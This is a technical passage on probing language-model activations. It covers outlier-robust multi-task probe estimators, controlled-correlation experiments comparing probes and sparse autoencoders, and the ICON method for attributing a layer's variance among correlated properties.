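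4. Refit each target again on all p inputs, with a penalty on the distance from the result of step 3.

If v is a target's weight vector from step 3, the last step chooses the w that minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xw‖² + (γ/√n)‖w − v‖

The distance in the penalty isn't squared, so its pull towards v doesn't grow with distance. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the solution is the separate estimate moved towards v by γ/√n, or v itself if v is closer than that. The final weights are therefore never further than γ/√n from the separate ones, however bad v is.

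The theorem sets γ to a multiple of √(p + log q), which makes γ/√n about as large as the error of a separate probe. So the guarantee of doing "no worse" than separate fitting holds only up to a constant factor. In the earlier example with 5,000 replies, 1,000 activation entries and ten targets, a separate probe's weights are a distance of about 0.45 from the true weights. With the γ that Tian and colleagues use in their simulations, a completely wrong v could increase that distance by as much as 0.22.

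Their other estimator, penalised empirical risk minimisation, replaces the first three steps with a single optimisation. Each target gets its own r-dimensional subspace and its own weights within it. The optimisation minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the angle between each target's subspace and a common one, which is estimated at the same time. The same final refit follows. The optimisation isn't convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. With outliers, Tian and colleagues can rule this out only in a region around the right answer.

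### What each part of the error bound costs

The theorems bound the distance between the estimated and true weights of every ordinary target. If the true weight vectors have length about 1, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is the smaller of the last row of this table and the sum of the first four rows. The right-hand column gives a lower bound that no method can beat across all the cases the model allows.

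| Source of error | Penalised method | Spectral method | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the shared directions | r√(p/(nq)) | √(pr/(nq)) | √(pr/(nq)) |
| Each target's weights on them | r/√n | √(r/n) | √(r/n) |
| Dissimilarity | √r · g | g | g |
| Outliers | s · r^(3/2) · √(p/n) | √(sr) | sr/√n |
| Separate fitting | √(p/n) | √(p/n) | √(p/n) |

If every constant is 1 and there are 5,000 examples, 1,000 inputs, fifty targets and five shared directions, separate fitting has an error of 0.45. The spectral method has an error of 0.14 from learning the shared directions and 0.03 from learning each target's weights on them. Doubling the number of targets lowers the 0.14 to 0.10 but doesn't change the 0.03, because the method still has to estimate each target's five weights from that target's own labels.

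Dissimilarity adds g to the error, and more data doesn't reduce this addition. For the spectral method, it can be up to √r times as large if the tilts are very uneven. With g = 0.1, sharing no longer helps once separate probes reach an error of 0.1, which takes about 100,000 examples.

The outlier term is the spectral method's weak point. One outlier among fifty targets adds 0.32 to the error bound, which brings the total to 0.49 even if g is 0, so the guarantee is no better than for separate fitting. This term doesn't depend on n, so collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. In the penalised method's bound, the same outlier adds only 0.10, and this amount falls as n grows, but the term for learning the shared directions is 0.32 instead of 0.14. These are upper bounds, and actual errors may be much smaller.

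The penalised method has a better guarantee than separate fitting only when the number of targets is well above r² and the share of outliers is well below 1/r^(3/2). With five shared directions (r = 5), that means well over 25 targets and well under 9% outliers. The spectral method matches the lower bound when there are no outliers and the tilts are fairly even, but neither method matches it when there are outliers.

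If the outlier targets also follow linear models, both methods predict them about as well as separate probes would. This matters for probing because an outlier target is often a property worth predicting, such as reply length, that depends on a different direction from the other targets.

### Making room for the outliers

Huang, Feng and Ying (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*, allow outliers into the shared subspace. Their method stacks the separate weight vectors without shortening any, keeps every direction whose singular value exceeds a threshold, and ends with the same penalised refit. The researcher doesn't need to know r or s. A strong outlier adds its own direction without displacing a shared one, because the number of directions isn't fixed in advance.

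In their simulations, Huang and colleagues divide the singular values by √q and set the threshold at 2.5√((p + q)/(nq)), which is 0.16 for the fifty targets above. With one outlier, the shared directions have values of about 0.44, well above the threshold. An outlier with a weight vector of length 5 has a value of 0.71 and gets its own direction. One with a weight vector of length 1 has a value of 0.14, which is too low to get its own direction, so its estimate depends on the final refit.

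If the method keeps k directions, the bound for ordinary targets is roughly

√(k/n) + √(pr/(n(1 − s)q)) + √(r/n) + √r · g

or √(p/n) if that is smaller. Outliers now cost mainly extra directions. In the example, going from five directions to six makes √(k/n) about 0.035, whereas the same outlier added 0.32 to the earlier spectral bound. The share s can take any value below 1, as long as the ordinary targets that remain are enough to lift every shared direction above the threshold. But k can be as large as r plus the number of outliers, so many outliers with unrelated directions still use up the gain.

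Huang and colleagues' main simulation had 100 targets, each with 150 examples and 80 inputs. The ordinary targets shared ten directions, while the outliers shared ten others and had weights about ten times as large. The researchers raised the share of outliers from 0 to 80% and recorded the largest error among the ordinary targets, averaged over 100 runs. Once outliers made up about 10% of the targets, relying on the directions found by Tian and colleagues' spectral method gave far larger errors than fitting separate probes. The method's final refit only brought the error back to the level of separate probes, even though the method was given the true values of r and s. The new method had lower error than separate probes at every share of outliers, including 80%, when only twenty ordinary targets were left.

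When the outliers instead had weights a tenth as large as those of the ordinary targets, the shortening step became harmful. Once more than half of the targets were outliers, their short vectors set the cut-off length, so the method shortened the vectors of all the ordinary targets.

The setup behind the 80% result was favourable because the outliers needed only ten directions. In another simulation, the outliers spread over 65 of the 80 dimensions. The new method still did better than separate probes, but its error rose as the share of outliers increased.

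### Splitting off the outliers

An older approach also identifies the outlier targets. It writes the matrix of weight vectors, W, as L + Z, where L has low rank and most columns of Z are zero. Each column belongs to one target, so a non-zero column in Z flags that target as an outlier. One version minimises

‖L‖_* + λ(‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_q‖) subject to W = L + Z

Here ‖L‖_*, the sum of the singular values of L, favours a low rank, and the sum of the column lengths favours columns that are exactly zero. Tian and colleagues suggest taking the shared directions from L instead of W, but leave testing to later work. According to Huang and colleagues, such decompositions need more computation and tolerate only a small proportion of outliers.

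Okazaki and Kawano (2024), in *Multi-task learning via robust regularized clustering with non-convex group penalties*, raise two more objections to the earlier robust methods of Chen and colleagues (2011) and Gong and colleagues (2012). These methods usually allow only one shared structure, so they can't represent a set in which some targets concern harm and others concern style. The penalty on column lengths also makes the outlier columns too short. In the simplest case, a target that deviates from the shared structure by 5 gets a column of length 5 − λ, and the remaining λ is wrongly left in the shared part.

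Okazaki and Kawano instead group the targets into clusters and model each weight vector as a cluster centre plus an outlier vector, which is zero for most targets. They also allow penalties that hardly shrink large outlier vectors. Estimating these vectors is equivalent to replacing the squared distance between a target and its centre with a robust loss. With the ordinary length penalty, this is the Huber loss. It grows quadratically at short distances and linearly at long ones, so a distant target has a limited effect on its centre.

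A flag shows only that a target's weights are unusual. For example, reply length would probably be flagged in a set of harm targets even if its probe were excellent.

### From 0 to 25 outliers

*Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis* (Liu and Weng, 2026) applies similar ideas to unlabelled data. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, and here each task is a separate dataset with its own leading directions. The method uses a Huber loss to estimate a shared centre for all the datasets, then moves each dataset's own estimate towards it by a limited amount, much like the final refit above.

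In one simulation, Liu and Weng generated 20 related datasets, each with 1,000 observations of 100 variables and three leading directions. They added between 0 and 25 outlier datasets, whose directions lay around a different centre, and ran each setting 100 times. As they added outliers, the error rose sharply both for pooled analysis, which combines all observations, and for averaging the subspaces estimated from each dataset. The robust method had a lower error than separate analysis at every number of outliers, both on average and for the worst of the related datasets. With heavy-tailed outlier data, the pattern was similar and some of the differences were larger.

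With 25 outliers, more than half of the 45 datasets were contaminated, while the theorem allows at most a quarter. The method therefore worked in the simulation with more contamination than its guarantee covers, but only for one kind of outlier.

### Conditions that probes may not meet

These theorems cover linear models and close relatives such as logistic regression, and they assume conditions that activations may not meet. The regression bounds require substantially more examples than inputs, which many probing datasets don't have. The inputs must also have similar variance in every direction, which outlier coordinates prevent.

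The contamination model also assumes separate examples for each target, but probes usually share the same replies. Correlated label mistakes can therefore make the bounds too optimistic.

Huang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. Liu and Weng also used smartphone sensor readings and images of handwriting. None of these experiments used language-model activations, so they don't show how much a robust estimator would improve a set of probes.

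### Averages over targets

An outlier target can also distort the evaluation, even if the researcher fits every probe separately. Suppose nine targets have an R² of 0.8 and the tenth has an R² of −6, like the probe in the earlier example that predicted exactly twice the right length. The average is 0.12, so the probes appear to barely work, although nine of the ten work well. R² has no lower limit, so a single target can lower the average by any amount.

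AUROC can't fall below 0, so an average can hide a failure on one target. If nine targets have an AUROC of 0.9 and one is at chance (0.5), the average is still 0.86.

Liu and Weng found a case in real data where pooling tasks improved the average result but worsened the lowest one. They treated sensor recordings from 30 volunteers as separate tasks and measured how much of the variance in held-out data the estimated directions explained. Compared with analyzing each volunteer separately, pooling raised the average from 67.7% to 68.3% but reduced the lowest figure for any volunteer from 59.2% to 53.5%. Their robust method raised both, to 69.6% and 62.1%.

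A study of several probes should therefore report the result for each target, along with the median and the worst case. In the R² example, the median of 0.8 and the worst case of −6 describe the results far better than the mean of 0.12. The median alone isn't enough, since it would still be 0.8 if four of the ten targets failed. Among fifty targets with small test sets, the lowest score will be low partly by chance, so that target is worth checking on fresh data. For a shared probe, the table should also include the score of a separate probe for each target, because a low score alone doesn't show whether sharing caused it.

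## Experiments that set the correlation between properties by hand

Simulations with random numbers can test an estimator, but they can't show what happens in a language model's activations. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell why a probe for one property also responds to another. The labels may be wrong, the model may represent the two properties as one, or the training data may contain too few examples in which they differ. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by generating the text themselves, because they then know every label, decide how often two properties coincide, and can test the probes on text in which the properties are unrelated. Rane and colleagues also controlled the correlations in their simulations for ICON, but without a language model.

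### Sentences with known labels

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for four properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced more than 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

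By default, the four properties are unrelated. To correlate science with positive sentiment, the researchers sampled extra positive sentences about science. To reach the highest correlations, they must also have left out positive sentences about other subjects. If a third of the sentences about other subjects are positive, the correlation can't exceed 0.82, even when every science sentence is positive. Two evenly split yes/no properties agree in 75% of sentences at a correlation of 0.5 and in 95% at 0.9.

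Mueller and colleagues kept the two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), fixed. On the activations of each model's middle layer, they trained a separate logistic probe for every value of every property, such as "science or not". They compared these probes with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn, without labels, to convert each activation vector into a longer list of numbers called features and to rebuild the vector from them. Many of the features are zero for any given vector. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept.

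The study covers several kinds of autoencoder. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the largest features for each input, here 128, and sets the rest to zero. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences. Mueller and colleagues trained the sparse shift autoencoder on the final layer instead of the middle one, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of the others.

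### How to score separation

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each value, such as science, Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated most strongly with the label in the training data, then computed its correlation with the label on the test sentences. They averaged these correlations over the values of each property and then over the four properties. For the probes, they used the score w·h + b instead of a feature.

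The properties are uncorrelated in the test sentences. Otherwise, a high score would not show that a feature tracks only one property. A feature that responds equally to two properties with correlation ρ has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each of them. It would score 0.97 on test data with ρ = 0.9, but it scores 0.71 on uncorrelated data.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, a study of such metrics, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this problem. As the correlation in the test data approaches 1, so does the MCC, even for thoroughly mixed features. They also show that a search over many features will find one that matches the labels by chance. By their approximation, the best of 4,096 random features correlates at about 0.2 with any given label on 400 examples. Mueller and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing features on one set of sentences and scoring them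 on another, in which the properties are unrelated.

A probe can classify every example correctly and still have an MCC below 1. For example, if its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2 for positive examples and between −2 and 0 for negative ones, the correlation is only 0.87.

Two further scores describe how properties and features match up. Both start from a table of how much each feature contributes to predicting each property. The disentanglement of a feature is

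D = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the feature's contributions across the properties, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four properties, a feature that helps predict only tense has D = 1, one that helps equally with two properties has D = 0.5, and one that helps equally with all four has D = 0. Completeness applies the same formula to a property's contributions across all features. A property that depends on a single feature has a completeness of 1. If there are 1,000 features and the property depends equally on ten of them, its completeness is 0.67.

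### Probes and autoencoders as the correlation rises

Probes had a clearly higher MCC than any of the autoencoders, as expected, since probes train on the labels. The probes' MCC stayed roughly constant up to a correlation of 0.5 between science and positive sentiment, then fell. The autoencoders were trained at correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. If the probes used the same values, their decline could begin anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. In a second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, the probes' MCC fell sharply from 0.9.

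Among the autoencoders, the sparse shift design generally did best, and its MCC held steady at every correlation below 1. Top-K autoencoders also did fairly well. Autoencoders that other researchers had trained on large collections of natural text were about as good as those trained on the generated sentences, but much better at recovering past tense.

All the autoencoders had high disentanglement but low completeness, so most features seemed to concern one property, while each property was spread over many features. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features levelled off at about ten features, but those using the simplest autoencoder design had not levelled off even at fifty. The high disentanglement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in Joshi and colleagues' tests the disentanglement score of deliberately mixed features rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as features per property increased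 from 1.5 to 10. An autoencoder with at least 128 features for four properties has at least 32 per property, well beyond that range.

### Why probes fail at high correlations

It may seem odd that the probes got worse at all, since least squares finds the right direction in the earlier example with truth and length, where the two labels correlate at 0.8. One likely reason is the penalty on large weights. Suppose the activation has two entries, x and y, each +1 or −1, and the label is simply x. The table shows the ridge probe that minimises the mean squared error with a penalty of λ = 0.1, for different correlations between x and y in the training data:

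| Correlation in training | Weight on x | Weight on y | Correlation of score and label on uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The last column barely changes up to 0.5 and then falls, much like the probes' MCC. When x and y are nearly always equal, their difference has little variance, so using it requires large weights. The penalty discourages large weights, so the probe splits its weight between the two entries. Mueller and colleagues' probes were logistic and had far more inputs, so this example only suggests an explanation.

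Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied a harder case. They generated 1,000 training examples in which the label and a confound agreed 90% of the time. One input followed the label, another followed the confound and was five times as large, and up to about 2,000 more contained only noise. Because the confound's input was larger, it could affect the score equally with a fifth of the weight, which adds a twenty-fifth as much to a penalty on squared weights. An ordinary logistic probe therefore relied heavily on the confound. To fit the roughly 100 examples where the label and the confound disagreed, it memorised their noise.

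This probe got worse on test data in which label and confound were unrelated as the number of noise inputs grew. Whitening the inputs first gave almost perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise inputs than examples, and still did much better than the unwhitened probe when there were more. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a whitened probe approaches in large samples with more noise inputs than examples. For the values in their experiment, the score depends about 46 times as strongly on the label as on the confound. In the two-entry example above, whitening would remove the weight on y at any correlation below 1.

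At a correlation of exactly 1, no adjustment of this kind can help. If every science sentence in the training data is positive and every other sentence isn't, the labels for "science" and "positive" are identical, so any fitting method gets the same data for both properties and returns the same probe. If the two properties are evenly split and unrelated in the test data, their labels differ in half of the sentences, and in each of those the probe is correct for only one property. Even if it is correct for both properties in all the other sentences, its average accuracy over the two properties can't exceed 75%.

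Separating the two properties requires information from elsewhere, such as a direction for sentiment already known from another dataset or an assumption about how the model encodes the properties. A few exceptions in the training data can also be enough in principle. In the two-entry example without a penalty, a single example with x = +1 and y = −1 leaves only the right weight vector. Mueller and colleagues also note that two sentences in which the properties don't coincide can be enough in theory. But a probe with thousands of inputs can memorise a handful of exceptions, as in Holstege and colleagues' data, without learning what distinguishes them.

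### Changing one property without the others

The probes and autoencoder scores suggest that the four properties are largely separate in the activations. Mueller and colleagues then tested whether steering, which means editing the activations as the model runs, could also change them separately. For each value of a property, such as science, they chose one autoencoder feature and set it to five times its maximum in the training data. They converted the edited features back into an activation, ran the rest of the model from there, and used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-probability of every value had changed.

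For a feature meant to control one value, they define

selectivity = |change in that value| / sum of |changes in values of the other properties|

The sum leaves out other values of the same property, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. A second score, independence, compares how much a value's own feature affects that value with how much features for other properties affect it.

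Each feature usually increased its intended value, but many unrelated values changed too, even with the best autoencoders. At a training correlation of 0.1, the three kinds of autoencoder had an average selectivity between 0.25 and 0.33 and an average independence between 0.21 and 0.31 in both models. If a feature has a selectivity of 0.3 and there are eight values belonging to other properties, those values change by an average of about 42% as much as the intended one.

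At a correlation of 0.1, the best feature of each autoencoder had a selectivity score between 0.74 and 1.21. Mueller and colleagues describe the best individual scores as high, but a perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score. Even at 1.21, the unwanted changes together came to more than 80% of the intended one.

Correlated training data can't be the main cause of this interference. It was already present at a correlation of 0.1, and raising the correlation to 0.9 didn't consistently make it worse. The final-layer probes probably didn't cause it either, since each predicted the other properties only at chance. Some of the side effects may come from setting a feature to five times its natural maximum, which may produce activations unlike any that the model or the probes have encountered.

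Two properties can be easy to predict separately but hard to change separately. In the earlier example with two independent coins, one probe uses x as its score for a, the other uses x + y as its score for b, and both are always right. Adding 1 to x, which moves the activation along the first probe's direction, raises both scores by 1. Raising only the first score requires also subtracting 1 from y. In a real network, later layers can spread the change to other properties, for example by using one property to compute another.

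When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of the two separate effects predicted the combined effect with an R² of at least 0.93 in every setting. This makes the side effects predictable but not smaller. In the coin example, the effects of any two changes add up exactly, whether or not either change is selective.

The edits in these tests used autoencoder features, not the probes' weight vectors, so the results don't show how selective it would be to steer along a probe's direction. The coin example is a reason to doubt that it would be very selective.

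### How far the results carry over

The generated sentences make the properties unusually easy to predict. A sentence counts as positive because the grammar picked words such as "brilliant" or "praised" from a fixed list, and the test sentences use words from the same lists. The truthfulness of a long answer is harder to predict, and its labels contain mistakes. Probes might start to confuse such properties at correlations well below 0.5, so 0.5 isn't a safe threshold for other data.

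The study also has only four properties, all categorical, and correlates one pair of values at a time. A real set of targets may contain numbers, such as reply length, and many of its members may be correlated at once. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of text and the small number of properties. They fitted each probe separately, so the experiment doesn't test whether a shared probe would handle the correlations better or worse.

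Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B are both small by current standards. *RAVEL* (2024), an earlier benchmark, used the larger Llama2-7B to compare how well interpretability methods separate the attributes in a model's representations. The best-performing method searches for representations spread across many activation entries and trains them to meet several causal requirements at once. This suggests that selective control may be easier to achieve by training for it directly than by choosing single autoencoder features afterwards.

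### Properties that the training task did not need

An older experiment controlled the network's own training data as well as the probes' data. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) investigated whether networks encode only the properties their training task requires. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The full dataset, MultiNLI, has 392,702 training pairs.

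For each of three grammatical properties, the researchers built a control dataset in which the property never varies. The tense dataset contains only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so knowing the tense can't help a network choose between the three answers. The other control datasets contain 102,452 pairs with singular subjects and 43,178 pairs with singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full dataset, in which the properties varied.

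They then froze the networks and trained probes on new sentences in which the property did vary. The probes were small non-linear networks with 200 hidden units. The words that determine the answer, such as the verbs for tense, didn't occur in both the training and test data, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising them. The table gives the range of probe accuracy across four network designs, where chance is 50%. "Pretrained" networks started from word vectors that had already been trained on other text, while "random" ones learned their word vectors from scratch:

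| Property | Pretrained, control data | Pretrained, ordinary data | Random, control data | Random, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 78–83% | 80–83% | 61–63% | 61–64% |
| Subject number | 76–80% | 77–82% | 67–71% | 67–70% |
| Object number | 72–75% | 73–76% | 62–64% | 64–65% |

Probes predicted tense about equally well whether or not tense could have helped the network with its task. The starting word vectors mattered much more, especially for tense, where accuracy fell by about 20 points without them. So most of what the tense probes found came from earlier training on other text. The remaining above-chance accuracy may come from information that the networks passed along from their input words rather than learned from the task.

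The control was imperfect because a program chose the sentences. Its labels agreed with the standard ones for only 88% to 89% of sentences, so the past-tense set probably contained some present-tense verbs. Still, networks trained on the control data did about as well as the comparison networks, or better, when tested on sentence pairs from the same restricted set, so the task evidently didn't require the missing variation.

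Ravichander and colleagues removed this weakness in a second experiment with artificial strings of letters. The network received two strings and had to decide whether both began with a or both began with b. The researchers inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter in some strings, and later trained a probe to predict whether a string contained it. In the simplest version, they added c to a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the task. In three other versions, its presence was correlated with the first letter of one string, with the first letters of both, or with the correct answer.

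The probe predicted c well above chance in all four versions, including the one with pure noise. It was less accurate on networks with fewer hidden units, although those networks did the main task just as well. Networks with spare capacity apparently retain information that the task doesn't require. Using a larger probe didn't reliably improve accuracy.

These experiments used simple word-vector sums and recurrent networks, which are older and much smaller than current language models. The design is also hard to apply to models trained to predict text, because tense and number directly help with that task.

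*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method that needs no special training data. It measures whether the directions that encode a concept align with the directions to which the model's prediction loss is most sensitive, and it uses control tasks to isolate the alignment specific to the concept.

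## Dividing a layer's variance among correlated properties

Ravichander and colleagues' probes could predict properties that the networks didn't need for their task. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to what a network relies on, especially when properties are correlated. If a network detects a patient's sex in a brain scan, a probe may also predict income from the activations, only because the men and women in the data have different average incomes.

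Rane and colleagues developed ICON to audit networks in this situation. It measures the share of a layer's variance that each property explains, given the others and the outcome. It also reports the share that none of them explains.

A property's share of a layer's variance can differ greatly from the score of a probe that predicts it. If a layer has 1,000 independent entries with equal variance and one of them is a copy of the truth label, a probe predicts the label perfectly, but that label explains only 0.1% of the layer's variance.

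### Unique and shared variance

When two properties are correlated, some of the variance they explain could belong to either. Three regressions are enough to measure this part. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses them to compare two predictors of brain responses, the activations of LLaMA2-7B and a more interpretable representation. For predictors A and B, the formulas are

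unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A and B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

In ICON, the properties are the predictors and the activations are what they predict. Suppose a layer has a single entry

h = 0.6 · harm + 0.4 · length + noise

where h, harm and length all have variance 1, and harm and length have a correlation of 0.5. Harm alone explains 0.64 of the variance of h. This is more than its squared weight of 0.36, because harm also stands in for length. Length alone explains 0.49, and the two together explain 0.76. So 0.27 is unique to harm, 0.12 is unique to length, and 0.37 is shared. The common importance scores differ in what they do with the shared 0.37:

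| Score | Harm | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| Partial R² | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Shapley R² | 0.455 | 0.305 | 0.76 |
| ICON | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Marginal R² is the share of variance a property explains on its own, so adding it up for two correlated properties counts the variance they both explain twice. Partial R² is the drop in R² from removing a property from the regression, so it omits this shared part. Shapley R² averages the increase in R² from adding a property over all the orders in which the properties could be added. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1980 book by Lindeman and colleagues. With two properties, Shapley R² splits the shared part equally, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. ICON assigns the shared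 part to the stronger property.

This rule works well when a property merely correlates with something the network encodes. If h = 0.8 · harm + noise, length has no effect on h, but its marginal R² is still 0.16 and its Shapley R² is 0.08. Its partial R² and ICON are both 0. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the Shapley method assigns an importance of 0.20 to an input whose coefficient is only 0.001.

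A joint regression can also find a property that a probe would miss. If h = 0.8 · harm − 0.4 · length + noise, length and h are uncorrelated, because length's negative direct effect cancels its positive association with h through harm. A linear probe can't predict length from h, but adding length to a regression on harm raises the explained variance from 0.36 to 0.48. Statisticians call this suppression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), which applies the same kind of subtraction to brain data, warns that suppression can make a predictor's unique variance look too large.

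### The algorithm

A real layer has hundreds or thousands of entries, which are themselves correlated. Rane and colleagues therefore use partial least squares (PLS) to reduce the layer to a few directions before dividing up the variance:

1. Standardise every activation entry and every property to mean 0 and variance 1. Add the outcome to the list of properties.
2. Extract pairs of weighted sums, one of activations and one of properties, with the PLS procedure described earlier. After each round, also subtract from the properties what their own sum predicts. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
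3. For each pair, rank the properties by their squared weights. Regress the activation sum on the properties, adding them one at a time in that order, and credit each property with the variance it adds. Statisticians call these increments sequential, or Type I, sums of squares.
4. Convert the credits into shares of the whole layer's variance and add up each property's credits over all pairs.

The share of property k is

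Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² · ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H)

where ΔSSᵢₖ is the variance that property k adds for pair i, Var(H) is the total variance of the layer, and γᵢ contains the weights that best reconstruct the layer's entries from the activation sum. Whatever remains after adding up the shares of all properties is the unexplained share.

In the example with harm and length, the layer has one entry, so there is only one pair and the activation sum is h itself. The PLS weights are proportional to each property's correlation with h, which is 0.8 for harm and 0.7 for length. Harm therefore enters first and accounts for 0.64 of the variance. Length adds 0.12, and 0.24 stays unexplained. If the layer also had a second entry of pure noise with the same variance as h, the total variance would double while the explained part stayed the same. The shares would fall to 0.32 and 0.06, with 0.62 unexplained.

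### Simulated images with known answers

To check the shares against a known answer, Rane and colleagues trained 90 small image networks on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The simulator had 100 properties, of which only 15 affected the images. The other 85 couldn't affect the activations, so their true importance was zero, but 60 of them had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15. The true importance of each of the 15 was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that property in the simulator.

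Each method received 500 test images and 30 of the properties. The researchers rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and measured its error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the true scores. An error of 0.34 means that about a third of the importance went to the wrong properties.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
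| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to irrelevant properties grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes, 8 to 16 for marginal R², and 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because probe scores aren't meant to be shares of variance.

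Partial R² is the stronger alternative to ICON. Its scores for irrelevant properties didn't rise with the correlation either, but they were 3 to 7 times as high as ICON's when the correlation was zero. This is probably due to noise. With 500 images, an irrelevant property explains about 0.2% of an entry's variance by chance, so 25 such properties together explain about 5%. ICON drops directions that explain little, which should remove much of this noise. One layer before the output, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to reach the same error.

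With unlimited data, the order could reverse. In the example with harm and length, the squared weights are 0.36 and 0.16, a ratio of 2.25. The partial R² values have the same ratio (0.27 to 0.12), while ICON's values have a ratio of 5.3. So ICON's advantage in the simulation is mainly evidence that it works well with few labelled examples.

### Artifacts inserted into skin images

Photographs of skin lesions sometimes contain rulers, plasters or pen marks, which networks can use as shortcuts for detecting cancer. Rane and colleagues deliberately created such a shortcut by adding the outline of a microscope lens to melanoma images. They varied the share of melanoma images with the outline from 0% to 90% and trained one network on each version of the data.

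They compared ICON with linear probes and two kinds of concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in activation space that stands for a property. The classic kind takes its direction from a linear probe and scores the property by how the network's output changes when the activations move along that direction. The other kind uses the difference between the average activations with and without the property. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues for a CAV that follows the property's own signal, because a probe's direction can move away from that signal to separate the classes better. When properties are correlated, though, a difference of averages mixes them, as in the earlier example with truth and length.

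When the researchers tested all ten networks on the same images, the lens's share of the variance that ICON could explain at the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the shortcut became more common in training. They then tested the network trained without the lens on images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. At every correlation, ICON attributed less than 1% to the lens in the last two layers. The linear probe attributed up to 12% to it, and both CAV scores stayed high.

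In another test, they inserted a timestamp that no network had seen in training, so that it correlated with the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The CAV based on averages gave it about 9%, and the classic CAV gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the test set.

These tests assume that an artifact missing from the training data has no importance in the last two layers. A network can't have learned to use such an artifact as a shortcut, but an artifact like a dark ring around the lesion could still change its activations. The simulation is stricter on this point because it measures the effect of changing each property.

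### Binge drinking and brain age

The true importance of each property is unknown for real brain scans, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's results with follow-up experiments. They first trained a network to distinguish middle-aged and older binge drinkers from people who never binge. It reached 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed about 40% of the output's variance to sex, more than to any other property, and almost no additional variance to binge drinking itself. Probes also ranked sex highly, but they ranked binge drinking and several health-related properties highly too.

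If the network was mainly detecting sex, it should do badly when sex doesn't predict binge drinking. The researchers retrained it on people among whom the two were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, although the small remaining advantage over chance may reflect some other signal.

A second network predicted people's age from their scans with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the few other properties it selected, leaving about 22% unexplained. Employment status ranked second in the probe results, after age. The output is a single number, the predicted age, so the probe was predicting whether someone had a job from that number. This works because retired people are older, even if the network does not use any other information about employment.

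The researchers took the five properties that each method ranked highest after age, eight in total, and ran two checks:

- They chose test groups in which a property no longer correlated with age. If the network used the property as a stand-in for age, its error should have risen. They could do this for six of the eight properties, and the average error never changed by more than 0.07 years. Employment status wasn't among the six, because the youngest group contained no retired people.
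- They tested whether the predictions still depended on each property after accounting for age and the other seven. This was true of the scan date, reaction time and alcohol use, which were also ICON's top three after age.

The agreement in the second check is weaker evidence than it seems, because ICON's scores did not separate all the properties that passed the test from those that failed. The three that passed scored 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001, and the next two, which failed, also scored 0.001. The checks still support the broader result that the network relied very little on any of the properties they could test.

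### Who gets the shared variance

Giving the shared variance to the strongest property is a convention, and other conventions would fit the data equally well. The choice matters most when two properties are about equally strong. If h = 0.5 · harm + 0.5 · length + noise and the correlation is again 0.5, the property that enters first gets 0.56 and the other gets 0.19, and which one enters first depends on random variation in the sample.

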